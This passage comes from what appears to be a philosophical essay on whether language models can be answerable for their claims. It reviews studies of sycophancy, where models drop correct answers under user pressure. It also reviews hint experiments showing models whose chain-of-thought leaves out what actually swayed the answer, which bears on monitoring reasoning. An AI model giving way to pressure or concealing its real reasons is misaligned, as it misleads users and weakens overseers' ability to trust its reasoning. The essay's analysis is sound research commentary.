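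"Commitment" can mean either devotion to a goal or an obligation that someone has taken on. Tests like these measure devotion, but Brandom's commitments are obligations. A speaker acquires one by making a claim, even if she doesn't care about the claim afterwards.

### Standing that others confer

At the other extreme, *Asymmetric Communication* argues that no test of ability could show that a machine has commitments. Having a commitment means occupying a position among people who can challenge and sanction one another and make one another bear the consequences. A medical examination can't show that someone is a judge, because being a judge depends on an appointment. On this view, a more capable chatbot is only more persuasive, and the people who use its answers remain responsible for them.

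This is the practice claim applied to machines, and it easily explains the case of the swindler, since his victims can hold him to his word whether or not he means to keep it. But communities can be wrong to exclude someone. For most of the nineteenth century, a married woman in England generally couldn't make a contract in her own name. The rule was unjust because she could give her word, keep it and explain herself as well as her husband could. If standing came only from the community, it would be hard to say what the community had overlooked by excluding her.

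Conferring a status on a system doesn't make it answerable either. In admiralty law a creditor can sue a ship and have it arrested, but nobody expects the ship to give reasons. Something is fully answerable only if it can respond to challenges and others are entitled to make them. Fleig-Goldstein's tests bear on whether a system can respond, and *Asymmetric Communication* is right that they don't settle whether others are entitled to challenge it.

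*Asymmetric Communication* also requires the assessment to be reciprocal, so a chatbot would have to hold others to what they say. An airline's chatbot can already turn down a claim because the passenger's dates don't match his ticket. On the paper's view, this would count as a refusal only because the airline lets it stand. The clerk's refusals also depend on the airline letting them stand, but she can object on her own account if a passenger lies to her.

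The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the position they now lack. An airline might give its assistant a permanent record of its promises, a budget for refunds and the authority to dispute claims. It might then cut the budget whenever the assistant made a promise it shouldn't have. Passengers could then hold the assistant to its word in most of the ways that matter to them, but Butlin and Viebahn would still ask whether a smaller budget was bad for the assistant or only for the airline.

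## How language models respond to reasons in tests

Several recent experiments test whether language models respond differently to evidence and to insistence. An airline using a model to settle disputes, for example, would want it to give way when a passenger produces a receipt, but not when he merely insists.

### Evidence and pressure

In AI research, "sycophancy" means a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured it in four small models with public weights. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, they gave it information supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

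| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected a wrong answer after the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

A model that always adopted whatever the latest message suggested would score 100% in all three columns. The two Llama models look rather like a weaker version of such a model, since they changed their answers more often under pressure than in response to evidence. Qwen3-8B did much better, correcting wrong answers about three times as often as it changed right ones.

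The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because any wrong answer counts as giving way but only the right answer counts as a correction. Disagreement is also some evidence of a mistake, so the three-year-olds who looked into their boxes again after a partner disagreed were being sensible. But a model that gives up seven right answers in ten because someone doubts them is giving the doubt far too much weight. All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so we can't assume these percentages hold for the newer models.

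Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training mainly made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to change its answers. It gave way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself after a note 53.7 points less often. But on questions about obscure people and works, the same training made it give way 41.9 points less often and correct itself 9.6 points more often, so a model can improve at both.

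The parts of the networks that contributed most to the two kinds of change overlapped substantially. This might mean that the models have no separate way of responding to evidence, though a person may also use one mental process to change her mind for good reasons and bad ones.

In these tests the pressure always favoured a wrong answer and the evidence a right one. Often both favour the same conclusion, and it is then hard to tell which of them moved the model. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, deal with this by varying them separately. One of their examples is the claim that a patient should receive antibiotics. Suppose that the evidence is a positive test for a bacterial infection and the pressure is a manager's request to treat. To take invented numbers, suppose a model puts the probability of the claim at 40% with neither, 70% with the evidence alone, 55% with the pressure alone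 and 75% with both. Then

effect of evidence = ½ × [(70 − 40) + (75 − 55)] = 25 points

effect of pressure = ½ × [(55 − 40) + (75 − 70)] = 10 points

In versions of the test without the evidence, the model instead gets an irrelevant remark that favors the same conclusion as the evidence, and in versions without the pressure, the manager says something neutral. The leaf served a similar purpose in the chimpanzee experiment.

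Guo and Cui tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 36 scenarios, and Gemma-3-12B on 12 of them. Large differences between models could change with the choice of controls or the required answer format. When told to resist pressure, some models moved in the opposite direction from the one the manager wanted, which means they were still responding to the manager.

Other people's answers can also be evidence. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models saw the answers of supposed peers before deciding whether to change their own. Models abandoned right answers when all the peers were wrong much more often than they corrected wrong answers when all the peers were right. Labelling peers as authorities made models more likely to adopt those peers' answer, whether or not it was correct. Following an authority is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else, but these models had already worked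 out their own answers.

### When a reason loses its force

Models pass a very simple test of Bayesian updating. According to *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), every model tested became more confident of a correct answer after receiving evidence for it. Undermining defeaters, such as the stone that explained the rattle in the chimpanzee experiment, are a harder test.

The closest equivalent for models is *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 1,440 problems about arguments that can fail. In some problems, new information stops a step in an argument from working, as the stone did. In others, it casts doubt on a premise or supports the opposite conclusion. The problems state their rules, and a separate program works out which conclusions still hold.

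Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, getting 82.4% of the problems completely right. Google's models have improved quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 34.5% at its best setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 62.9%. But on tasks that required identifying exactly where the support for a conclusion fails and what defeats it, Gemini 3.8 Flash got everything right only 57.5% of the time, although its average mark for partly correct answers was 93.6 out of 100. The researchers didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

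These tasks are harder than the chimpanzees' in one way, because the model has to identify what went wrong, while an ape only had to switch boxes. But the task also makes it clear that the model should look for failures, and none of the model's own conclusions depend on the result, which makes it easier to assess the reasons, just as a debating judge can assess both sides without having an opinion of her own.

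The evidence about models is almost the reverse of the evidence about apes. The chimpanzees gave up their own choices when a clue no longer supported them, but perhaps without thinking about the clue as evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash answers questions about whether one thing supports another, which McDowell thought no animal could ask, but the test doesn't show that it would apply the answers to its own conclusions. A better test would let a model rely on a source during a long task, mention in passing that the source was faulty, and check whether the model withdrew everything that depended on it.

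### Whether models state the reasons that moved them

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers plant hints in questions to test whether this reasoning includes what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 models with public weights 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints. Each hint favoured a wrong answer, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor. Young counted a hint as influencing a model if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

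Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 35.5% for hints that presented the wrong answer as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% for hints that presented it as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

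These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young tried a second method, which searched for telltale words and used three other models to judge unclear cases. This gave 82.6% overall. For hints about the professor, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude Sonnet 4. One reason may be that a model can mention the professor and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, without acknowledging that it relied on the hint.

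Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may also have happened by chance. In those cases, the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports a similar test on eleven models, which gave the hinted answer more often with a simple hint than without one. Its measure of how much of the hint's influence the models left out of their reasoning ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is newer and more capable than gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI also made, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give a fuller account of what influenced it.

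Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. The instructions asked the models only to choose an answer, so leaving the hint out of the final answer need not be concealment.

People, too, sometimes sincerely give reasons that weren't theirs, which psychologists call confabulation. The shoppers who praised identical stockings probably did this. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Many explained choices they hadn't made, and one said he liked earrings, although the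 woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

Young's closest equivalent to the stocking experiment was moving the favoured wrong answer to the top of the list. This changed only 186 answers in nearly 6,000 attempts, so position had little effect on these models. But the models were answering questions that had right answers, unlike the shoppers, who were choosing between identical stockings.

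Someone who gives the wrong reason for a choice may still have had a reason for it. The man who praised the earrings may have had a good reason for preferring the other woman. Likewise, a professor's opinion is a normative, though not conclusive, reason to believe an answer, so a model that adopts the answer without mentioning the professor may still be reacting to a reason.

The failure matters more for answerability. Suppose a chatbot refuses a refund because of something in the passenger's wording, but tells him his ticket has expired. He can prove the ticket is valid without affecting what caused the refusal.

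### Defining a concept and applying it

GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe this and many similar cases in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

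Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half that random guessing would get wrong. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. There seems to be no published retest on newer models, so these rates may well be out of date.

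The researchers use a contrast with people to explain why this matters. Let *f*\* be the correct way of sorting cases under a concept, and let *S* be a small set of questions. Then

*S* is a keystone if every human interpretation *f* that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with *f*\* everywhere.

Strictly, the set of questions *S* must also contain no unnecessary questions. Exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few questions can detect every misunderstanding. If a model passes the exam and still misapplies the concept, it must have misunderstood it in a way that people don't.

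Testing a neural network raises Kripke's puzzle for the examiner. Sums with small numbers can't show whether a pupil means addition or "quus", a rule that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but not for larger ones. A teacher can ignore this possibility because pupils never mean "quus", but she can't assume the same about a neural network.

However, a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people. In *Peer Instruction* (1997), the physicist Eric Mazur described students who could recite Newton's third law but thought that a heavy truck exerts more force on a light car than the car exerts on it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this problem by also requiring several correct classifications. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further questions.

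The students seem to have had a consistent mistaken idea, that heavier things push harder. To test whether the models were consistent too, the researchers asked each model for an example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%, so this inconsistency isn't inevitable in language models.

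GPT-4o came close to meeting one of Davidson's requirements for thinkers, because it got the rhyme wrong by a standard that it could apply itself. But Davidson also required a thinker to recognise that it might be mistaken, and a model that judges its own example in a separate query has no way to identify the example as its own.

Brandom's speakers must also avoid claiming more than they are entitled to. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, applies this idea to 75 essays from GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 150 by human experts and non-experts. The models' essays contained nearly twice as many groups of three parallel phrases as the experts' did, and twice as many empty gestures of hesitation per sentence. Bakhshi combines such counts into a score:

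score = (rhetorical devices × empty hesitations) / (genuine qualifications + 1)

All three quantities are averages per sentence. The models scored 0.017 and the experts 0.009, and Bakhshi concludes that the models claim more than they visibly support.

The score can't establish that, though the results do show a difference in style. The score doesn't depend on whether the claims had any support, so an essay with no empty hesitations would score zero however wild its claims were. The labels also came from a language model, without a formal check against human judges. And Bakhshi had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may be why they hesitated so much.

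The evidence that models are good at inference is much better, at least in mathematics. Deveci and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, solved 98% of the problems in MATH-500, a set taken from mathematics competitions. But it solved only 20.4% of the researchers' own problems, and on a test called Belief-R it almost never withdrew a conclusion when new information required it. Further training raised its score on the researchers' problems to 53.3% but did not improve its results on Belief-R.

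These results are compatible because adding a premise can undermine the inference about the match but not a valid proof. A model can therefore become excellent at proofs without learning when to withdraw a conclusion.

### What the scores can settle

The ladder for comparing animals also works for the tests of evidence, defeat and hints, but the tests of definitions and style aren't directly relevant to it.

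| Study | Models | Highest rung supported | Simpler explanation still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Four small models | Second, most clearly for Qwen3-8B | Copying an answer from the latest message |
| Deveci and colleagues | 18 models | Second, with part of what the third requires | Applying explicit rules without using them on its own conclusions |
| Young | 12 models | Second | Repeating whichever answer the hint singles out |

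Even much better scores wouldn't settle whether models are bound by conceptual norms. One reason, familiar from psychology, is that performance is only defeasible evidence of competence, as Millière and Buckner point out. A model may succeed because its training text contained the questions or because a superficial pattern happens to correlate with the right answers. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. They recommend new questions, careful controls and experiments that alter a network's internal states to find out what its answers depend on.

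Even those experiments would leave the question about norms open, as experiments on the network that learned to add did. An examiner who marks GPT-4o's word as wrong is applying the rule for rhyme herself. On the weaker reading of the norm claim, GPT-4o may also be bound by that rule and have made a mistake. On the stronger reading, the mark can't count for or against the model until somebody settles what makes a thing responsible for its judgments.

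Tests can still rule out some systems as speakers in Brandom's sense. Such speakers have to keep track of which challenges remove their entitlement to a claim and which they can answer. A model that withdrew any claim that someone contradicted would not be doing this, however its users treated it. In Ma and colleagues' test, Llama-3.2-3B comes fairly close to withdrawing every contradicted claim, and Qwen3-8B does not.
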